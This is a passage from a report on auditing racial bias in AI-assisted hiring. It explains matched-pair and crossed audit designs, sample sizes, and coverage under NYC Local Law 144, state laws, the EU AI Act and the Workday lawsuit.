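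Competition between applicants can also make the process unfair. Dwork and Ilvento describe a company that interviews candidates in order and stops when it accepts one. It may consider each interviewee fairly, but anyone listed after the accepted candidate never gets an interview, so a biased ranking can affect who is hired even if the reviewer never looks at the scores. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) notes that when a process selects a group of people and then scores them, a person's score may depend heavily on who else is in the group. A ranker could put two matched applicants on the same number of shortlists and still harm one by always placing that applicant with stronger candidates.

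### What different kinds of access allow

Researchers who audit algorithms have traditionally left real users out to keep control of the test, as *Why am I seeing this* (2024), a paper on auditing online recommendations, explains. An audit of a hiring process has to include these users, because the reviewers make the decisions. How much an auditor can learn depends on who grants access:

| Access | What the auditor can change | What the test identifies |
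|---|---|---|
| Applications sent from outside | One name for the whole process | Total gap |
| Replay inside the employer's system | The AI's name and the reviewer's name separately | All four callback rates, and so the total gap and both routes |
| Vendor's test of its own component | The name the AI sees | Changes in the AI's output, but not their effect on callbacks |

Sending test applications from outside resembles what *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) calls a sock puppet audit, in which researchers create fake user accounts to see how a system treats them. This method needs no permission and captures real decisions by recruiters who do not know about the test. It can identify a route by which discrimination occurs only if the auditor knows that the employer hides the name at one stage.

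A few applications to a single vacancy also reveal little about that employer. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) points out that many employers that discriminate may still treat all the fictitious applicants in an audit the same, because they would not have called any of them back, whatever their race. Like *A Discrimination Report Card*, it addresses this by also using the results for other jobs.

For a replay, the auditor runs past or fictitious applications through a copy of the employer's system and has recruiters judge the results. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) uses "second-party audit" for work by paid experts with access to the algorithm or its data who report to the company, and sometimes to the public. Such access is rare. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, says in the University of Washington's *People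 mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns.

An auditor should not change the names on real people's live applications, because this would expose those people to the bias the audit is looking for. It is safer to use copies and ensure that the reviewers' answers do not affect anyone. If the AI rejects an application before anyone reads it, the auditor records the result as no callback, whichever name the reviewer would have seen.

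The employer will not know what reviewers would have thought of the applicants the AI rejected unless it lets some of them through. Bana, one of the researchers who studied the pymetrics records, told HR Dive that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants past the AI stage to see how they fare, and should probably do so regularly.

Vendors can run thousands of tests on their own components at little cost. If changing the name never shifts the output by more than the noise floor, the vendor has good evidence that there is no AI-route gap from names. If it shifts the output by more than that, the vendor cannot tell how many callbacks this affects. Multiplying the difference by a pass-through figure from an experiment would give only a rough guess, because those figures ranged from almost 0 to more than 1.

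### What can spoil the comparison

Matched applicants should not compete in the same ranking. Suppose an employer interviews the top five applicants, and the White-named version of an application ranks fifth and the Black-named version sixth. The auditor records a callback for one and a rejection for the other. But if each had applied without the other, both might have ranked fifth, in which case the audit created the gap. The software may also flag two nearly identical résumés as duplicates and merge or reject them. In a replay, the auditor can rank the whole applicant pool twice, with only one version in it each time. An outside auditor can send one application to each vacancy, or send different résumés with alternating names, though the different résumés still compete in the way Phillips described.

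The AI's output may reveal the name it was given, and an auditor cannot show reviewers a summary that begins "John Harris, a dedicated social worker" under the name Diego Hernandez. The auditor can have the summarizer write "the applicant" and "they" instead. This nearly always worked in the study by Nghiem and colleagues, but if the employer's summaries normally contain names, the audit then tests a slightly different product. Alternatively, the auditor can replace names, pronouns and email addresses afterward, as Bohren and colleagues did with their letters. The auditor should leave every other difference in place, including a warmer adjective or a missing certificate, because the AI-route gap is supposed to measure those differences.

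One output per name is not enough because of the noise floor. If 300 reviewers read summaries of 25 résumés, with one summary per name, the result still rests on only 25 pairs of summaries. Generating several outputs per name and dividing them among the reviewers is better. The auditor should also show some reviewers summaries from two runs under the same White name, as a baseline for their decisions.

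The choice of résumés also affects the results. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, changing the name was more likely to cause a large change in the evaluative sentence when the applicant had held more jobs, and usually less likely when the résumé matched the job well. An auditor can learn more from each test by including plenty of résumés with long work histories or imperfect matches to the job, but must then weight the results to estimate the gap for typical applicants.

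Reviewers who know about the test may check the AI's output more carefully, so the AI-route gap may shrink along with the reviewer-route gap. An employer can tell recruiters that it audits its hiring from time to time without saying when, and mix the test applications into their normal work. If that is impossible, the auditor can give reviewers a reason to answer honestly. Bohren and colleagues promised to match managers with real candidates who resembled the fictitious ones they rated highly. This rewards careful answers, but a manager who wants to look unbiased may still hide a preference.

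The vendor may update the model during the audit. If the auditor generates outputs for the White-named applications in March and the Black-named ones in April, the effect of an update in between would look like an effect of the name. The auditor should ask the vendor to keep the version fixed, generate the outputs for both names in random order, and rerun the same few applications every day to detect unannounced updates.

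### How many decisions the audit needs

Small gaps require very large audits. With the formula for two independent groups, detecting a 1-point gap at a 10% callback rate takes

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 7.84 / 0.01² ≈ 14,100 applications per group,

or about 28,200 in all. This would hold for a total gap in an ordinary audit or an average AI-route gap in a crossed one.

Testing one stage at a time can take far fewer applications than testing the final outcome. Suppose the AI passes 20% of applicants to the reviewer, who calls back half of them, so the overall callback rate is 10%. If the AI passes only 18% of Black-named applicants and the reviewer treats everyone equally, the final gap in callback rates is 1 percentage point. A direct test of the AI has to detect a 2-point gap at a pass rate of about 20%, which takes roughly 6,300 applications per group and no work by recruiters. If instead the AI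 is fair and the reviewer calls back 50% of the White-named applicants it passes and 45% of the Black-named ones, the final gap is again 1 point. A test that shows reviewers only applications the AI has passed has to detect a 5-point gap at a callback rate of about 50%, which takes about 1,600 applications per group.

It is much harder to find out whether the AI and the reviewer make each other's bias worse. This effect, called an interaction, is the difference between the two AI-route gaps:

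interaction = [Y(W, W) − Y(B, W)] − [Y(W, B) − Y(B, B)].

Suppose the auditor divides N decisions equally among the four combinations, and let σ² be the variance of a single decision, p(1 − p). The average AI-route gap compares one half of the decisions with the other half, so its variance is 4σ²/N. Each separate AI-route gap uses only half of the decisions, which doubles the variance to 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between these two separate gaps, which doubles the variance again, to 16σ²/N. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many decisions as detecting an average gap of the same size.

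For the example with the 7-point total gap, where the average callback rate is 27%, the requirements are:

| What the auditor wants to detect | Size | Decisions needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI-route gap | 5 points | 2,500 |
| Average reviewer-route gap | 2 points | 15,500 |
| Interaction | −2 points | 62,000 |

An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows the same problem. They sent 1,001 applications to automotive companies to test whether the gap between White and Black names depended on work experience. The gap was about 12 points without experience and 4 points with it. With adjustments for city, the standard error was about 2.2 points for the average effects of race and experience but 4.4 points for the interaction between them, so even a difference of about 8 points between the two gaps was not significant at the 5% level.

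Few employers could collect 62,000 decisions, so most will only be able to estimate the average gap for each route. They should not report that there is no interaction just because they failed to detect one. Using the same résumés in all four combinations, like pairing, somewhat reduces the number of decisions needed.

Decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other, which raises the numbers. If each reviewer works with only one combination of names and makes m decisions, the auditor should multiply the sample by

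1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 40 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, and the 2,500 decisions become about 7,300. If every reviewer sees all four combinations equally often, on different applications, a strict or lenient reviewer affects them all alike and most of this penalty disappears. But reviewers may also differ in how biased they are, so results from five recruiters say little about the other 50 at the company. Applications for the same job are related in the same way, so the auditor should spread the test over many jobs and allow for both kinds of clustering when calculating the margins of error.

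### A recommended sequence

An auditor with no inside access can only send applications from outside, and should report the total gap without attributing it to the AI or the reviewer. With the employer's cooperation, it makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

1. Find out which names and other personal details the AI and the reviewers see, and who can open the original application. Report this along with the model's version and settings.
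2. Run the AI several times on unchanged applications, then replace each name with another from the same group. Report the noise floor and how often the AI's decision changes in each case.
3. Replace White names with Black names and the reverse. Report the average difference in scores or pass rates, and the flip rate beside the rates from the unchanged and same-group tests. If the output changes no more than it did in those tests, the next step needs only one set of AI outputs, shown to reviewers under both names.
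4. Run the crossed replay with as many reviewers and jobs as possible. Report all four callback rates, the AI-route gap for each name the reviewer sees, the reviewer-route gap for each name the AI sees, and the margins of error. Report how often reviewers opened the original application too, because a reviewer who never does so depends entirely on the AI's version.
5. Send matched applications from outside. Report both groups' callback rates, the difference and the ratio between them, and the number of pairs in which only one applicant got a callback. If the total gap clearly differs from the one in the replay, the reviewers may have behaved differently during the test, or the replay may have left out part of the process.
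6. Repeat the AI tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer changes its criteria, and the crossed replay whenever the AI's results change or many new reviewers join. Report the date and model version each result applies to.

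## Whether bias-audit laws cover AI that assists a human decision

None of the main laws on AI in hiring requires an employer to test the AI and the reviewer together. New York City requires an annual audit of some hiring software, depending on how much weight the employer gives its output. State laws and the EU AI Act mostly cover more tools but leave employers and vendors more freedom in how to test them.

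### New York's threshold

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

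The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly in its rule. A tool meets the threshold only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment

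A recruiter who rejects low-ranked applicants without opening their résumés relies on the output alone, so the ranker needs an audit even if a person chooses among the rest. If she reads every résumé and gives the score no more weight than the applicant's experience, the law does not apply, although the score could still determine the outcome of every close case. Employers may also misjudge this weight, because people's accounts of how much they rely on AI are a poor guide to how much it influences them.

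It is less clear whether the law covers summarizers. The rule's examples of simplified output are scores, tags, recommendations and rankings, and it excludes tools that only translate or transcribe existing text. Summarizers do more than that, because they select and reword. A sentence about how well the applicant suits the job resembles a recommendation, but a summary of only work history may not count as simplified output, even if the recruiter reads nothing else.

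### What a New York audit calculates

The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

In the rule's example, 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) move forward, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex and for each combination of sex and race. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though it might violate other laws.

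Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, a ratio of 0.79, just below regulators' threshold of 0.8. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids the problem, but the audit then doesn't check for bias against those applicants.

Missing data can also change the result. The example excludes 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 60 of them were Black and 10 of those 60 had moved forward, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.77. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratios for many audited tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

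For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a gap among the top applicants, who get the interviews. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If only the 20 highest scorers get interviews, and 15 of them are White and five are Black, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

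The rule is also unclear about whose decisions the audit measures. Its example of a selection rate is 40 of 100 Hispanic women getting an interview "after use of" a tool, which could reflect the recruiter's choices as well as the tool's. For a scoring tool, the calculation uses only the scores. A published ratio may therefore describe either the whole process or only the AI, and neither kind of ratio separates the AI's effect from the reviewer's.

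Several employers can share one audit based on their pooled records. Pooling can hide gaps at individual employers, much as it hid gaps for individual positions in the pymetrics records.

### Why the impact ratio and a matched-pair audit can disagree

An impact ratio compares real applicants, whose qualifications differ, while a matched-pair audit holds qualifications fixed. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply to each of two employers for nursing assistant jobs. The first employer's ranker passes everyone with a certificate. The second's also requires a certificate, but rejects one in six certified applicants with Black names:

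| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with a certificate | 50 | 50 |
| White applicants who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Black applicants with a certificate | 35 | 60 |
| Black applicants who pass | 35 | 50 |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Gap between matched certified applicants | 0 points | 17 points |

The first ranker fails the usual 0.8 test but treats matched applicants the same. If the job does not require the certificate, this could be unlawful disparate impact. The second ranker discriminates against Black applicants, but its impact ratio is still perfect because those applicants are better qualified.

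A low impact ratio therefore does not show that a tool rejected qualified people. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) calls the Black and Asian applicants in the pymetrics study who would have been recommended if rates were equal "qualified", but the researchers could not measure whether they were.

### Few published audits and little enforcement

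In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits published by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer that has posted nothing might not use AI to screen applicants, might have decided that its tool falls below the threshold, or might have completed an audit and withheld the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties because they describe its role differently.

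The published results are probably better than those of hiring software in general. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,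 NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published bias audits, so the review could not find employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to investigate why it received so few complaints. This is a serious gap because applicants rarely know whether a tool screened them. The policy may be changing under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and more aggressive enforcement. The alert concentrates on pricing and subscriptions, but it also advises companies to inventory their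 automated hiring tools.

### State laws with wider coverage

California's employment regulations took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They cover a computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", so they lack New York's threshold. They clearly cover a tool that ranks applicants, and very likely cover a summary that recruiters use to choose interviewees.

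California's employment regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. They do not require testing, although Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that they do. A good matched-pair audit could therefore help an employer defend itself, but ignoring bias that an audit found could hurt its defense. Employers must also keep data from automated-decision systems for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). If they keep the AI's outputs alongside the reviewers' decisions, an auditor could compare the two.

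Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, even unintentionally. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the law covers generative AI, forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to disclose their use of AI. The law does not require an audit. In June 2026, the state postponed its detailed rules on disclosure, so employers must give notice without final instructions on how to do it.

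A Connecticut law that takes effect on October 1, 2027, covers tools whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. It requires notices rather than audits. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the tool.

Colorado's 2024 AI act also used a "substantial factor" test, and defined it broadly. The definition covered AI-generated content used as a basis for a hiring decision if the content could alter the outcome, which would include many summaries. The act required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and carry out impact assessments, but did not prescribe an impact ratio or a matched-pair test. Lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and efforts to rewrite it continued, so employers should check the current text.

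### Recruitment tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to recruit or select people, including by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. Coverage depends mainly on what the developer designed the tool to do, so an employer cannot avoid coverage by giving the output slightly less weight.

The act exempts some tools that do not materially influence decisions, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply to AI that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their likely performance at work. A ranker almost certainly does this, and so does a summarizer that judges an applicant's fit. A developer could more plausibly argue that a summarizer that only lists past jobs is preparatory, although what it leaves out can still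 change the decision. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

Developers of high-risk tools must check their training data for bias and assess whether the product meets the act's requirements before selling it. The act does not specify an impact ratio or a flip rate. Developers must also design the tools so that people can oversee them and override their output, and must help those people stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. An employer could formally meet these requirements even if its recruiters almost never overrode the AI, and only a test that includes the recruiters would show whether their oversight affects decisions.

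These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment tools until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Employers should confirm the final date. The postponement would not change which recruitment tools count as high-risk.

### The case against Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). He says in his complaint that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

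Mobley did not apply to work at Workday, so he needed a legal theory that made a vendor responsible for its customers' hiring. Federal employment laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She did not accept his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join.

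In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to imply that the California company was instead subject to the laws of all 50 states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

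At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Mobley has not yet proved that the software selected any group at a lower rate, that it rejected people without human review, or that employers had delegated their decisions to it. Workday denies discriminating. A matched-pair audit could test whether the software responds to names, but the disparate-impact claims depend on how real applicants fared. Workday and its customers hold most of the records of those outcomes.

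### When the AI writes and a person decides

US discrimination law applies mainly to decisions, such as whom to interview. Zollo and colleagues point out that generated text does not correspond directly to a decision. An applicant with a worse summary has to show that the summary contributed to her rejection.

To win a disparate treatment claim, the applicant usually also has to prove that the employer acted because of her race or sex. If the AI wrote a weaker summary because of her name and the reviewer never saw the name, perhaps nobody at the company meant to discriminate. The closest precedent is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when an unbiased manager fires someone because of a biased supervisor's reports. But that ruling depended on the supervisor's motive, and software may not have one in the legal sense. The applicant's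 case would be stronger if the employer had learned from an audit that its AI marked down applicants with Black names and kept using it.

An applicant can win a disparate-impact claim without proving intent. She normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the gap between groups, but if she can show that the steps in the employer's process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter when an AI and a recruiter decide together. A crossed audit could separate their effects, but applicants rarely have the access it requires. If the employer shows that the practice is necessary for the job, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

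The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize them, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. The commission had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. The order did not change the statute, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has, and states can still enforce their own laws.

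### When names change decisions but favor no group

If changing an applicant's name changes the AI's answer about equally often in each direction, that may fall outside both kinds of discrimination. In the study by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, favored Black names by only 0.14 percentage points, a net difference of about 34 pairs out of 24,024, which could easily be chance. But in at least 547 pairs, one applicant passed while an applicant identical except for the name failed.

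The model selected both groups at almost the same rate, so this is not disparate impact. A New York audit of such a tool could report an impact ratio close to 1.

Disparate treatment is a closer fit, because federal law protects individuals as well as groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot excuse discrimination against some Black employees by treating others well. A Black applicant rejected because of her race would therefore have a claim even if the same AI favored another Black applicant. But she would have to show that her race caused the rejection, rather than the letters in her name. She probably cannot show this if replacing her name with another Black name changes the decision as often as replacing it with a White one, and federal discrimination law does not forbid arbitrary decisions.

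Even if race affects some decisions, an individual applicant may be unable to prove that it affected hers. Suppose replacing an applicant's name with one from another racial group changes 5% of decisions, and replacing it with a different name from the same group changes 4%. Race would then explain only about one in five of the changes that occur when the racial group is switched, but a civil court usually requires proof that race more likely than not affected the decision.

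The EU AI Act may offer a different remedy because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, including against inconsistencies. A ranker that ranks an applicant differently when only the name changes could violate this requirement even if no group is disadvantaged.
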